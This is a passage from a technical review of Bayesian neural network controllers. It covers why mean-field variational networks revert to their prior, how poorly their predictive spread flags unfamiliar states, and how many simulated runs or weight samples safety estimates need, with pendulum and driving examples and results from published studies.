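In the extreme case, every unit returns to the prior. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) proved that the predictions of the best mean-field Gaussian converge to those of the prior as the hidden layers become wider. In the same limit, the exact posterior instead converges to a Gaussian process (a distribution over functions) that fits the data.

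The proof compares the fitted distribution with the prior, which is always an available choice and has a KL divergence of zero. The best approximation must do at least as well as the prior, so its KL divergence cannot exceed its gain in fit. A finite dataset limits that gain, however wide the network is. The KL divergence includes half the sum of the squared means, so that sum is limited too. But the network divides its output by the square root of its width to keep the prior's predictions at a constant scale. The average output therefore shrinks as the network gets wider.

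The theorem assumes a normal likelihood with constant noise, a standard normal prior on every weight and a fixed dataset. The activation function must have limited slope and be odd, meaning that changing the sign of the input changes only the sign of the output, as with tanh. With an odd function, incoming weights centred on zero give an average hidden value of zero. The output weights then cannot change the average prediction unless the means of the incoming weights also move away from zero, which increases the penalty for departing from the prior.

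ReLU is not an odd function, and Coker and colleagues constructed a dataset on which wide ReLU networks do not return to the prior. The average hidden value under the prior is positive and depends on the input, so a small shift in all the output weights is enough to fit some functions. This does little to help control a pendulum, because the average is the same for leans of 0.5 and −0.5, which need opposite torques. On a simple dataset with targets of −1 and +1, a very wide ReLU network also stayed close to the prior. On the other datasets, the distance from the prior followed no clear pattern as the ReLU networks grew wider, but the fit always became worse.

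Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, trace part of the problem to the many equivalent copies of each solution. A normal distribution around one copy has a larger KL divergence from the prior than a mixture covering all the copies, even when both make the same predictions. This difference affects training because it is not constant. It disappears when the fitted distribution equals the prior, so the objective favours returning to the prior. For sixteen hidden units that all behave differently, reordering them alone accounts for a difference of up to ln(16!), or about 31.

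### What the theorems imply for sixteen hidden units

Sixteen units is far from the infinite-width limit. For a network with one hidden layer, Coker and colleagues give an explicit bound on the average prediction. At the input (1, 0) and width 16, the bound allows a torque of up to about 0.2 times the KL divergence. A KL divergence of 5 therefore allows full torque, so the bound does not rule out a useful controller.

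The bound is also very loose. For 100 demonstrations with noise of 0.5, the formula that Kurle and colleagues use limits the KL divergence of a tanh network to about 100. The bound would then guarantee an average torque below 0.1 only if the network had more than 600,000 hidden units. In practice the effect appears at much smaller widths. Coker and colleagues found that, with two data points, the average prediction was within about 0.01 of zero above a width of 1,000.

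In *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026) give a sharper threshold for networks with one hidden layer and no activation function, where the output is a product of two layers of weights. They prove that at most one hidden unit has a non-zero mean at the optimum, and that none does if the network is wide enough. For two standardised inputs, a data precision of 40 and best-fitting weights of total length 1, the means are guaranteed to be zero above 800 units. By this measure, a network with sixteen units seems small enough to avoid the problem.

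However, that threshold assumes a fairly wide prior, with standard deviations of about 0.71 for the incoming weights and 0.25 for the outgoing weights at width 16. The argument depends on the width only through the product of these two numbers, so it also works for other priors. If every weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the product is 0.01. A network with the original prior would need 5,000 hidden units to reach the same value. With 0.05, the equivalent width is 80,000. (If 0.05 is a variance, it is only 200.)

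A narrow prior can therefore prevent a small network from learning anything from its data. Suppose the inputs have a typical size of 1, the demonstrated action is u = −x, and the noise is 0.5. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the mean controller stays at exactly zero for up to 25 demonstrations. If the input is instead a lean angle with a typical size of 0.3 radians, the controller stays at zero for up to about 280 demonstrations, and reducing the prior standard deviation to 0.05 raises that to about 1,100.

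By contrast, ten demonstrations moved the one-weight controller's mean to −0.29. With two layers, the action depends on a product of weights. Two weights of 0.1 have a product of only 0.01, so small moves away from zero increase the prior penalty but barely improve the fit. The data must be strong enough for a larger move to improve the fit by more than it increases the penalty.

These exact figures do not apply to ReLU controllers with constants, though narrowing the prior increases the KL penalty for a given response in the same way. They also do not apply to the networks with a fixed first layer, where only one layer contributes to the KL penalty.

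### Easier proofs, weaker evidence

Narrow weight distributions make safety proofs easier. For example, the controller with output u = −θ and sixteen equal units has a mean torque of −0.5 at a lean of 0.5 radians. If only its output layer is random, and every output weight and the output constant can vary by two standard deviations, the torque can vary by 0.48 when the standard deviation is 0.1. When the standard deviation is 1, the torque can vary by 4.8, which includes full torque in the wrong direction. No safety proof could cover all those weights, because some of the controllers would drop the rod.

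A narrower weight distribution does not make the mean controller safer. If a proof covers changes of up to 0.2 in each weight, it covers two standard deviations when the standard deviation is 0.1 and four when it is 0.05. Four standard deviations sounds like a stronger result, but the proof covers the same networks in both cases. If the narrower prior has also weakened the mean controller's response, the controller may have a smaller safety margin than before.

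A narrow prior also limits how uncertain the controller's output can be. Data normally narrow a weight's distribution, so the prior spread is roughly the largest spread the weight can have. Suppose all the weights of the earlier controller, with output u = −θ, are now random and still follow the prior. At a lean of 1 radian, the sampled torques have a standard deviation of about 0.2 if the weights' standard deviation is 0.1, and about 4.4 if it is 1. An alarm that triggers when the torques' standard deviation exceeds 0.3 would not go off with the narrow prior, even though the controller had learned nothing about how uncertain it should be.

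The mean-field approximation can reduce the uncertainty further. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) compared the approximation with the exact posterior for linear regression in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*. They found that it overstates predictive variance on average for inputs like the training data, but understates it for inputs in other directions.

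For example, suppose a linear controller has one weight for lean and one for velocity, each with a prior standard deviation of 1 and a data precision of 40. The two inputs are equal in every demonstration. At the familiar input (1, 1), the exact standard deviation of the action is 0.16, and the mean-field value is 0.22. At (1, −1), where the demonstrations don't constrain the action, the exact value is 1.41, but the mean-field value is still 0.22. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the exact and mean-field values at (1, −1) are 0.14 and 0.12. They are closer only because the narrower prior has made the exact posterior overconfident as well.

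### Scaling the prior to the network

A simple improvement is to choose weight priors that give sensible actions. *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2021) recommends dividing the variance of the output weights by the number of hidden units, because otherwise the prior's predictions can vary too much in wide networks. For the pendulum, the standard deviation could be 1 for the first-layer weights and 1/√16 = 0.25 for the output weights. Ignoring the output constant, the torque at (1, 0) then has a standard deviation of 1, which matches the permitted range.

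Under this prior, the weights for u = −θ add about 8 to the KL term if training balances the two layers to minimize that term, compared with 200 when every weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1. But this contribution grows with the square root of the width, reaching 80 for 1,600 units. Scaling fixes the range of actions under the prior, but wide networks can still return to the prior.

Designers can also reduce the weight of the KL term. Zhang and Randrianarisoa calculated how fast its multiplier must fall as a linear network becomes wider. If the multiplier falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the width, a suitable constant recovers the average prediction of the exact infinite-width posterior. Recovering the variance requires a multiplier that falls in inverse proportion to the width itself, but at that rate the average prediction moves all the way to the least-squares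 fit. No schedule of the kind they studied recovers both the average and the variance.

Activation functions and width also matter. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) recommends ReLU over the sigmoid for wide mean-field networks, and the sigmoid only where a limited width suits the task.

### Priors on functions and learned priors

Another approach is to put the prior on the controller's actions instead of its weights. An engineer may have no view about a particular weight but may well know that the torque should oppose the lean and change smoothly. Working with functions also avoids penalising some irrelevant differences between networks. Zhang and Randrianarisoa note that, if the prior and the fitted distribution over functions both come from distributions over weights, the KL divergence between the function distributions is never larger than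 that between the weight distributions.

If a prior is specified directly as a Gaussian process, its KL divergence from the functions of an ordinary finite network can be infinite. *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) avoids this by keeping the usual weight prior and adding a penalty for functions the designer considers implausible. This is equivalent to modifying the weight prior, so the method can still fit a mean-field Gaussian. However, the paper applies the method to predicting ships' paths, and a prior that suits this task may not suit a controller that steers a ship.

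*Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2025) also performs inference over functions, comparing networks by their outputs at a set of measurement points. It replaces the mean-field Gaussian with a group of networks trained together by functional Stein variational gradient descent. A controller's posterior would then be a finite group of networks, with no weights in the remote tails of a normal distribution but also no smooth density around each network.

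A designer can also learn the weight prior. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2024) adjusts both the weight priors and the activation functions until a wide network with one hidden layer behaves like a chosen Gaussian process before it is trained on any data. Earlier work needed deep networks with complex priors to do this. The method could give a controller a realistic range of actions from the start, but a wide network fitted with a mean-field Gaussian might still return to that prior regardless of the demonstrations. Learned activation functions could also make safety proofs harder, since the method of Lechner and colleagues relies on ReLU or other piecewise-linear functions.

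## How well does the posterior's spread show what the controller does not know?

The spread of a fitted posterior can mislead a designer for three reasons. The fitted distribution may differ from the exact posterior. The exact posterior may itself be badly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities don't match how often its predictions are correct. Even a perfect measure of uncertainty about the right action would not show whether that action is dangerous.

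### What independence does to the spread

The earlier controller has one weight for lean and one for velocity, and the two inputs are always equal in its demonstrations. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves every demonstrated action unchanged, so the exact posterior is a long, thin ridge. A mean-field Gaussian cannot tilt to follow the ridge, and the KL divergence heavily penalises probability placed off it. Each weight's fitted spread is therefore only what it would be if the other weight were fixed. With a prior standard deviation of 1 and a data precision of 40, the fitted standard deviation of each weight is 0.16, compared with 0.71 under the exact posterior.

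Mean-field inference can overstate or understate the uncertainty in the controller's actions. Odgers and colleagues prove for linear regression that the ratio of mean-field to exact variance, averaged over the principal directions of the exact posterior, is always 1. In the two-weight controller, the ratio is about 1.98 in the demonstrated direction and 0.02 in the other. The imbalance can grow with more weights. In a test with 1,024 weights and all inputs along one line, the mean-field predictions on that line were almost as uncertain as the prior's, although the exact posterior's were much more certain. Odgers and colleagues also trained two small neural networks of different widths on the same curve, and the wider network had much larger uncertainty intervals where there were data. This is only preliminary evidence for networks, but it suggests that an alarm based on the posterior's spread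 could go off in familiar states and miss unfamiliar ones.

### Uncertainty between two familiar regions

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove a limit that applies directly to the pendulum's controller. Take a fully connected ReLU network with one hidden layer and an independent normal distribution for every weight. Let r be a point on the straight line between inputs p and q. Then

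Var[u(r)] ≤ Var[u(p)] + Var[u(q)]

if either of two conditions holds:

- The line passes through the origin, and r is closer to the origin than both p and q.
- Only one input changes along the line, that input passes through zero, and it is closer to zero at r than at p or q.

For example, suppose an engineer records recoveries from leans of about 0.5 radians on either side, but stops each recording before the rod gets near upright. The recordings cover the states (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), and the line between them passes through the origin. If the torque has a standard deviation of 0.1 at both states, it cannot exceed 0.14 anywhere on that line between them, so an alarm set to go off at a standard deviation of 0.3 will never do so there. Changing the prior or the optimiser cannot remove this limit while the weights remain independent and normal.

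The reason is easiest to see with the first layer held fixed. The variance of the torque is then

Var[u] = Σ Var[wᵢ] · ReLU(aᵢ)² + Var[b₂]

where wᵢ is the output weight of hidden unit i and aᵢ is its input, which changes linearly along the line. Each squared ReLU is zero on one side and a rising parabola on the other, so neither it nor the sum can bulge upward in the middle. Correlated output weights would add terms that can be negative. These could cancel much of the variance at the demonstrated states and leave it large between them. A random first layer adds another contribution, which Foong and colleagues bound separately.

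The limit is tighter for Lechner and colleagues' networks with a fixed first layer if their output weights are independent. The variance at any point between two states then cannot exceed the larger of the variances at those two states, wherever the origin is.

The theorem does not cover every gap. If the demonstrations stay within 0.2 radians of upright, it sets no limit on the spread at 0.8 radians, because the spread can grow outwards. Shifting the inputs before training also moves the region the theorem covers, because the origin is wherever the network's inputs are zero.

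To check that the limit comes from the approximation, Foong and colleagues fitted networks with 50 hidden units to two separate clusters of points. The mean-field network gave no more uncertainty between the clusters than at them, whereas Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method that approaches the exact posterior, gave much more.

Deeper networks can in principle do better. Foong and colleagues prove that, for any continuous mean and variance, some mean-field Gaussian over the weights of a network with two hidden layers matches them as closely as desired. But training did not find it. In the gap between the clusters, the fitted standard deviation was often about ten times too small, and extra layers did not help. When they started training from a distribution with the right spread in the gap, training removed that spread, so the objective is at least part of the cause. *Understanding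 Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports a better result for a network with three hidden layers, which showed clear uncertainty in the gap, although less than HMC. This disagreement doesn't affect controllers with one hidden layer, like those of Lechner and colleagues and of Zeng and colleagues.

### How good is the exact posterior?

A closer approximation to the posterior may not give a better controller. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tested whether a closer approximation improves image classification. They ran HMC on 512 specialised processors. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the computation was equivalent to more than 60 million ordinary training passes over the data. They compared the result with mean-field inference, a single ordinary network and a deep ensemble,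 which averages ordinary networks trained from different random starts, and then repeated the test on images corrupted by noise, blur and similar faults.

| Method | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) | Same answer as HMC, clean (%) | Same answer as HMC, corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 70.9 | 94.0 | 86.0 |
| Mean-field | 86.5 | 75.4 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
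| Deep ensemble | 88.5 | 77.0 | 91.5 | 79.3 |
| Single network | 83.4 | 71.0 | 85.5 | 72.0 |

The agreement figures for HMC compare one run with two others. The mean-field network matched HMC less closely than the deep ensemble did, though many researchers don't consider the ensemble Bayesian. HMC was the most accurate method on clean images, but on corrupted images it did no better than a single network and clearly worse than the mean-field network.

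A closer approximation to the posterior was not always better calibrated either. On clean images, the mean-field network was more confident than HMC and also better calibrated, because HMC's predictions tended to be correct more often than their confidence implied. HMC is an imperfect reference, since its runs did not fully agree about some of the weights, although Izmailov and colleagues found no sign of this disagreement in the predictions.

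### Weights that the data never test

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) explain the failure on corrupted images. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, which is stored as zero. The weights attached to those pixels never affect the fit, so their posterior is the same as their prior. If noise later brightens a corner pixel, each sampled network multiplies the pixel's value by a random weight. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights sets these weights to zero, so the network ignores the noise. The same happens whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant across the data. On heavily pixelated photographs, for example, HMC was right 44 per cent of the time and the ordinary network 69 per cent. On digits with altered brightness or added fog, an HMC network with a different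 prior did no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble's accuracy stayed above 90 per cent.

A controller could fail in the same way. Suppose the pendulum's controller is linear and has a third input, a motor fault reading that is zero in every demonstration, so the weight on that input keeps its prior distribution. If the prior standard deviation is 1, a fault reading of 0.5 adds a random torque with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each sampled controller's action. The spread correctly shows that the state is unfamiliar, but the random torque makes the sampled actions worse. Averaging the sampled actions would cancel this torque in a linear controller, but generally not in a ReLU network.

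The mean-field approximation gives no protection against an input that is always zero, because the weight on that input also stays at its prior. It can help when two inputs always move together. In the two-weight controller, it gives the action much less spread than the exact posterior does at the unfamiliar input (1, −1). The controller therefore acts more steadily there, but its spread gives less warning that the input is unfamiliar. This may partly explain why mean-field networks did better on the corrupted images.

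Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that is narrow in the directions in which the training inputs barely vary. It improved accuracy on most shifted data, especially data with added noise. For a controller whose alarm relies on the posterior's spread, this prior has a drawback, because it removes the spread in directions that the demonstrations did not cover.

### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Later evidence confirms that good calibration on familiar data does not guarantee good detection of unfamiliar data. *Natural gradient descent for improving variational inference based classification of radio galaxies* compared HMC, Bayes by Backprop and the newer iVON algorithm. HMC took seven days, Bayes by Backprop 40 minutes and iVON 25 minutes. On galaxies like those in the training data, iVON had the lowest average calibration error, 8.4 against 12.8 for Bayes by Backprop and 14.8 for HMC, although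 results for the two variational methods varied a lot between runs. iVON could recognise images from optical telescopes as unfamiliar, but it could not reliably pick out radio galaxies recorded by a different radio telescope, which HMC did most reliably. This harder case is probably closer to what a controller meets in practice, such as the same road with a slightly different camera.

In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) drew up to 10 million samples from the posteriors of networks with more units than they needed. Many individual weights looked almost as if they had been drawn from the prior, with a mean near zero. Yet the networks had learned from the data, and their weights were correlated in intricate ways that a mean-field Gaussian cannot represent. This helps explain why wide networks can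 fail to learn from the data under a mean-field approximation but do learn from it when their posteriors are sampled.

Even the exact posterior may be a poor guide to what the controller does not know. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) restricted the hidden-layer weights to a finite list of up to 200,000 candidates, which gives an exact formula for the predictive distribution. In many settings this distribution had several separate peaks, each from different candidates that fitted the data well. For candidates chosen to fit especially well, the predictions did not become more certain as the network and the dataset grew together. They suggest that the full Bayesian prediction may be poorly calibrated. Their prior is artificial, and a continuous one might fill in the space between the peaks, but that would not make the predictions narrower.

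### Certain of the action, certain to fall

Suppose inference is exact and perfectly calibrated. The controller is u = w · θ, where θ is the rod's lean, and the engineer records 10,000 demonstrations on a rod 30 per cent lighter than the one the controller will balance. The demonstrator always applies u = −0.8θ, which is enough to balance the lighter rod. The rod typically leans by 0.3 radians, the assumed noise is 0.5 and the prior standard deviation of w is 1.

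The data precision is 10,000 · 0.3²/0.5² = 3,600, so the posterior has a mean of −0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.017. The heavier rod needs a weight below −1, which is 12 standard deviations away, so practically every sampled controller will drop it. Starting at rest from a lean of 0.3 radians, the rod passes the safety limit of 0.9 radians in about 1.3 seconds. At a lean of 0.5 radians, the sampled torques differ by less than 0.01, so an alarm based on their disagreement would not go off.

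The posterior correctly describes what the demonstrator would do. But whether the rod stays up depends on the dynamics and the safety limit, and the likelihood includes neither.

A controller can choose the best action and still fail. If the rod leans 0.85 radians and is falling at 0.5 radians per second, it will pass 0.9 radians within three steps even under full torque. The sampled networks might all correctly agree on full torque. But near upright, a disagreement of 0.3 in torque changes the speed by only about 0.14 radians per second in one step, which the next few actions can easily correct.

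### How small errors lead to unfamiliar states

A controller's errors can carry the system into states that its training data doesn't cover. Suppose the demonstrator applies u = −1.2θ − 0.2ω and never lets the rod lean more than 0.1 radians, while the learned controller applies the same torque plus a constant 0.05. This looks like an excellent fit on the demonstrated states. In the closed loop, however, the rod comes to rest where the torque balances gravity. Solving θ − 1.2θ + 0.05 = 0 gives a lean of 0.25 radians, which is 2.5 times the largest lean in the data. The network is extrapolating beyond 0.1 radians, and a further error there could make the rod lean even more.

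Testing on held-out demonstrations would not reveal this, because their states also come from the demonstrator. Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, describe the same problem in models that predict a system's motion, where training on single steps leaves out the states that the model's own errors would produce. They instead score the model along its own simulated paths during training, and report better long-range predictions on 18 dynamical systems and on data from an unstable robot. To train a controller in a similar way, someone would have to supply the right actions for the states it reaches. Their method also replaces the likelihood with another loss, so the resulting distribution does not approximate the ordinary Bayesian posterior.

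### Can a flawed spread still rank states?

Defenders of BNN controllers can reply that an alarm only needs the spread to be larger in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones, even if the standard deviation is inaccurate. A designer can then choose the threshold by experiment.

Some results suggest that a Bayesian network's confidence can help identify unfamiliar inputs. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by showing their HMC networks familiar and unfamiliar images. Given one of each, the networks were less confident about the unfamiliar image 86 per cent of the time when it came from a set of similar photographs, and 88 per cent when it showed a house number. Deep ensembles scored 85 per cent on both sets. A method designed specifically for detection scored 88 and 99 per cent, so a designer who only wants to detect unfamiliar inputs may not need a Bayesian network.

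Foong and colleagues ran a harder test of the ranking on mean-field networks, using measurements from a ship's propulsion system. They started each network with five data points and then added 50 more, always choosing the one where the network's predictions had the largest spread. If the spread ranks inputs by unfamiliarity, this should work better than choosing at random. The table gives the final error on a scale where always predicting the average scores about 1. The reference method is exact inference for an infinitely wide network.

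| Hidden layers | Mean-field, chosen by spread | Mean-field, chosen at random | Exact reference, chosen by spread | Exact reference, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

With one hidden layer, choosing points by spread was six times worse than choosing at random. The network kept selecting points far from the origin and missed whole clusters near it, as the theorem suggests it would. Foong and colleagues chose this dataset because approximate methods had already failed on it, so the result shows that ranking by spread can fail badly, not that it usually does. The exact reference did about three times better when it chose by spread rather than at random, so its spread was useful for choosing points.

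Multiplying the spread by a constant cannot fix a bad ranking of states by uncertainty, because it leaves their order unchanged. Odgers and colleagues also found that mean-field predictions usually matched the exact ones best when their variance was reduced on familiar data and reduced less, or often increased, on unfamiliar data, so a single multiplier cannot suit both.

### Richer posteriors and Bayesian last layers

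Restoring the correlations between weights does address the ranking. The method that takes the least computation is to train the hidden layers normally and fit a joint normal distribution, with correlations, to the output weights alone. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reported that this restored the uncertainty between two groups of data points even with the first layer fixed, whereas treating the output weights as independent did not. For the pendulum's controller, the distribution over the 17 output weights needs 170 numbers instead of 34, which adds negligible computation.

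A Bayesian last layer represents uncertainty only about how to combine the hidden units. If two states produce the same hidden values, the torque has the same distribution in both, even if one of the states is new. In a state where every hidden unit outputs zero, the torque's spread comes only from the output constant.

Other methods keep distributions on all the weights. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* builds correlated weights from thin matrices and reports much better detection of unfamiliar inputs than with the mean-field Gaussian, though deep ensembles sometimes predicted better on familiar data. Fan, Ohn and colleagues (2025), in *Variational bagging*, fit the approximation repeatedly to resampled data and combine the results. They show that this can recover the missing correlations even when each fit is mean-field.

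None of these methods would help with the heavier rod. Its controller had only one weight, so there were no correlations between weights to miss, and its posterior was already exact. To find out whether the heavier rod would fall, a designer has to run the sampled controllers on it or on a model of it.

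## What can be learned about safety by sampling weights?

A designer can draw several sets of weights while the controller is running and raise an alarm if their outputs differ widely. The designer can also run the controller many times in a simulator and count how many runs stay safe. Michelmore and colleagues did both with a Bayesian steering network in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

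### An alarm based on disagreement

The network received small greyscale camera images and chose a steering angle from a set of bins. It learned from examples of a person or CARLA's autopilot driving at noon in clear weather. Michelmore and colleagues fitted the posterior in three ways: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), mean-field variational inference, and Monte Carlo dropout, which keeps switching off random units after training and treats the resulting variation as uncertainty. Only the last few layers were random, so the earlier layers had to process each image just once.

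Their main measure, decision confidence, is the probability that a freshly drawn network's action lies within a chosen distance of the action the car takes. If 65 of 100 draws fall within that distance, the estimate is 0.65. A second measure, mutual information, uses the probabilities that each draw gives to all the bins:

mutual information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

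The entropy H is zero when a prediction puts all its probability on one bin, and it grows as the probability spreads out. Mutual information is therefore high when each draw gives a confident prediction but the predictions differ.

| Reading | Response |
|---|---|
| Decision confidence below 0.6 | Brake safely and tell the operator to take control |
| Decision confidence from 0.6 to 0.7 | Slow down and alert the operator |
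| Decision confidence of 0.7 or more, but mutual information above 0.45 | Slow down |

For example, suppose three quarters of the draws assign probability 1 to going straight and the rest assign probability 1 to turning hard left. Decision confidence is 0.75, high enough to avoid the first two warnings, but mutual information is 0.56 nats, so the car slows down.

Both measures can miss a close decision if all the draws agree on how close it is. Suppose every draw gives left a probability of 0.51 and right a probability of 0.49. If each draw's action is its most likely bin, decision confidence is 1 and mutual information is 0. A well-trained network could make such predictions when the road is free on both sides of an obstacle, and the car might switch sides from one image to the next without a warning.

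### The obstacle test

In the first test, the car started 40 metres from a stationary vehicle. Michelmore and colleagues ran it without the alarm, saw where the uncertainty rose, and used those runs to choose the thresholds. They preferred this to using recordings of another driver because those might contain states that their controller would rarely reach.

The alarm raised the variational controller's estimated probability of a safe run in unfamiliar conditions from 0.00 to 0.90, both with a margin of 0.05. In the familiar scene, the car with the alarm had an estimated safety of 1.00 and never stopped to request help.

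This shows that disagreement among the draws can give a useful warning, but the thresholds came from earlier runs of the same scenario and might work less well in another, such as one with a pedestrian at a junction. The test also provides little evidence about false alarms. Nearly every unfamiliar run without the alarm ended in a collision, so there were almost no harmless runs in which the car could have stopped unnecessarily. Results from the familiar scene show that the car doesn't always brake, but it might still brake whenever the weather changes.

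### How many runs are enough?

The margin of 0.05 comes from a general formula. Let X be 1 if a run is safe and 0 if it is not, let p be the true probability of a safe run, and let p̂ be the share of safe runs among n independent ones. For any positive number λ, Markov's inequality gives

P(p̂ − p > t) ≤ exp(−nλt) · (E[exp(λ(X − p))])ⁿ

The expectation is at most exp(λ²/8) because X lies between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is then at most exp(n(λ²/8 − λt)), which is smallest when λ = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²). Errors in the other direction have the same bound, so the chance of an error larger than t is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). To keep that chance below g, the designer needs

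n > ln(2/g) / (2t²)

With t and g both equal to 0.05, this takes 738 runs. Halving the error t quadruples the number of runs, so reducing t to 0.001 raises the number to about 1.84 million. Reducing the chance of failure g from 0.05 to 0.001, with t still at 0.05, only raises it to 1,521. The formula does not depend on the number of weights, so it applies equally to the pendulum's controller and to a large camera network.

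Fewer runs are enough if the designer only wants to rule out a high failure rate. If the true failure probability were 0.001 or more, the chance of 2,995 safe runs in a row would be below 5 per cent. However, the designer must fix the number of runs in advance and cannot rule out that failure rate on this basis if even one run fails.

The formula also shows how noisy a live alarm can be. With 100 draws and g equal to 0.05, the error in decision confidence can reach 0.14. A reading of 0.65 could then come from a true value below 0.6 or above 0.7, although the car should respond differently to each. Reducing the error to 0.05 takes 738 draws per image, but the 5 per cent chance of a larger error applies to each image separately. Keeping the chance of any larger error to 5 per cent over a run of 1,000 images would take 2,120 draws per image.

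### Why the least restricted approximation was not the safest driver

The second test measured safety at a roundabout. The car started about 10 metres from the entrance and had to take the first exit without crossing set boundaries. Michelmore and colleagues trained the controllers in one type of weather and tested them in several.

| Method | Estimated probability of a safe run |
|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.766 |
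| Variational inference | 0.91 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, without rain | 0.87 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, with rain included | 0.58 |

HMC makes no assumption about the shape of the posterior, yet its controller was less safe than the variational one, by more than the two margins of 0.05 combined. Michelmore and colleagues attribute this to HMC's wide variance, which they say made more of its paths cross the boundaries. The car always took the most likely bin, so the variance did not directly add randomness to the steering. But when a prediction is spread over many bins, the most likely one has only a small lead, and a slight change in the image can put another bin ahead.

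The result also fits what Izmailov and colleagues found with corrupted images, since new weather could likewise make the output depend on weights that training had not tested. Still, this was not a clean test of exact inference, because HMC sampled only the last layers of a network trained with dropout.

Dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training weather, but it failed badly in the rain. Its overall score depends heavily on how often it rains in the test. A fall from 0.87 to 0.58 would be expected if a third of the runs were rainy and all of those failed. If only a tenth had been rainy, the same controller would have scored about 0.78. Michelmore and colleagues suggest using low scores like this to decide where to collect more training data.

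### What the estimate assumes

The sample-size formula accounts only for sampling error and assumes that simulated runs follow the same distribution as real ones. If the probability of any event can differ by up to d between the simulator and the road, the probability of a safe run on the road could be as low as p̂ − t − d. For example, if p̂ is 0.999, t is 0.001 and d is 0.02, the designer can rely only on a probability of 0.978. More simulated runs reduce t but not d, which is usually unknown.

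A designer who uses the same runs to choose the best of several settings and to report its safety may overstate that safety, because the chosen setting may have been lucky in those runs. To cover 20 settings at once, the designer can divide g by 20, which raises the number of runs needed for each setting from 738 to 1,337. Alternatively, the designer can test the chosen setting on 738 fresh runs.

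No finite set of runs can establish safety for unlimited time. Suppose the pendulum stays up in all 738 runs of 30 seconds. At 95 per cent confidence, the chance of a fall in 30 seconds could still be as high as 0.4 per cent. If the risk stayed constant at that level, the pendulum would stay up for an hour only 61 per cent of the time and would almost never stay up for a day. The risk might also grow with time. A slow drift that always topples the pendulum after 40 seconds would cause no falls in these runs.

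### Checking every input for each drawn network

Simulation can miss a dangerous state if no simulated run reaches it. In *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) address a related problem by sampling the weights but not the inputs. They draw networks and use an existing verification method to check, for each one, whether any input in a region breaks a stated property. The share of networks that pass estimates the probability that the property holds throughout the region.

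For the pendulum, the property could be that the torque opposes the lean at every angle from 0.2 to 0.5 radians when the rod is at rest. With sixteen ReLU units, the graph of torque against angle consists of straight segments joined at no more than sixteen points. We can therefore tell whether each sampled network has the property by checking the sign of the torque at the joins within the range and at both ends of the range.

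Each check takes a lot of computation for larger networks, so Cardelli and colleagues try to stop sampling early. After every draw, they recalculate how many they need using Massart's bound, which is tighter when the probability being estimated is close to 0 or 1. To estimate that probability to within 0.075, with at most a 0.075 chance of missing that margin, the fixed formula requires 292 draws. If every draw passes, the sequential method can stop after roughly 100.

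In an experiment on handwritten ones and sevens, Cardelli and colleagues varied part of an image and measured how often the sampled networks' outputs stayed nearly the same. As they allowed larger changes to the image, the probability of passing this test fell gradually for HMC and variational inference, but dropped almost directly from 1 to 0 for dropout. The three methods had similar accuracy, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

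The traffic-sign network had more than four million weights, and Cardelli and colleagues searched for harmful inputs with gradient-based attacks instead of proving that none existed. An attack can miss a harmful input, which makes the estimated safety too high. HMC was the most robust method on traffic signs, although it had been less safe than variational inference at the roundabout. The ranking of the methods evidently depends on the task and on what counts as safe. All these estimates also have sampling error, which Wicker and colleagues avoid by calculating a lower bound.

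### Missed alarms and false alarms

An early study, *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2018), used uncertainty to predict crashes up to five seconds ahead. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) compared alarms based on dropout with alarms based on disagreement within deep ensembles. They measured missed and false alarms in simulator tests that covered 265 driving failures, caused either by bad weather or by deliberately faulty networks.

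| Method | Failures caught 1 second ahead (%) | Correct alarms 1 second ahead (%) | Failures caught 3 seconds ahead (%) | Correct alarms 3 seconds ahead (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 draws | 98 | 39 | 83 | 34 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100 | 81 | 84 | 71 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 89 |

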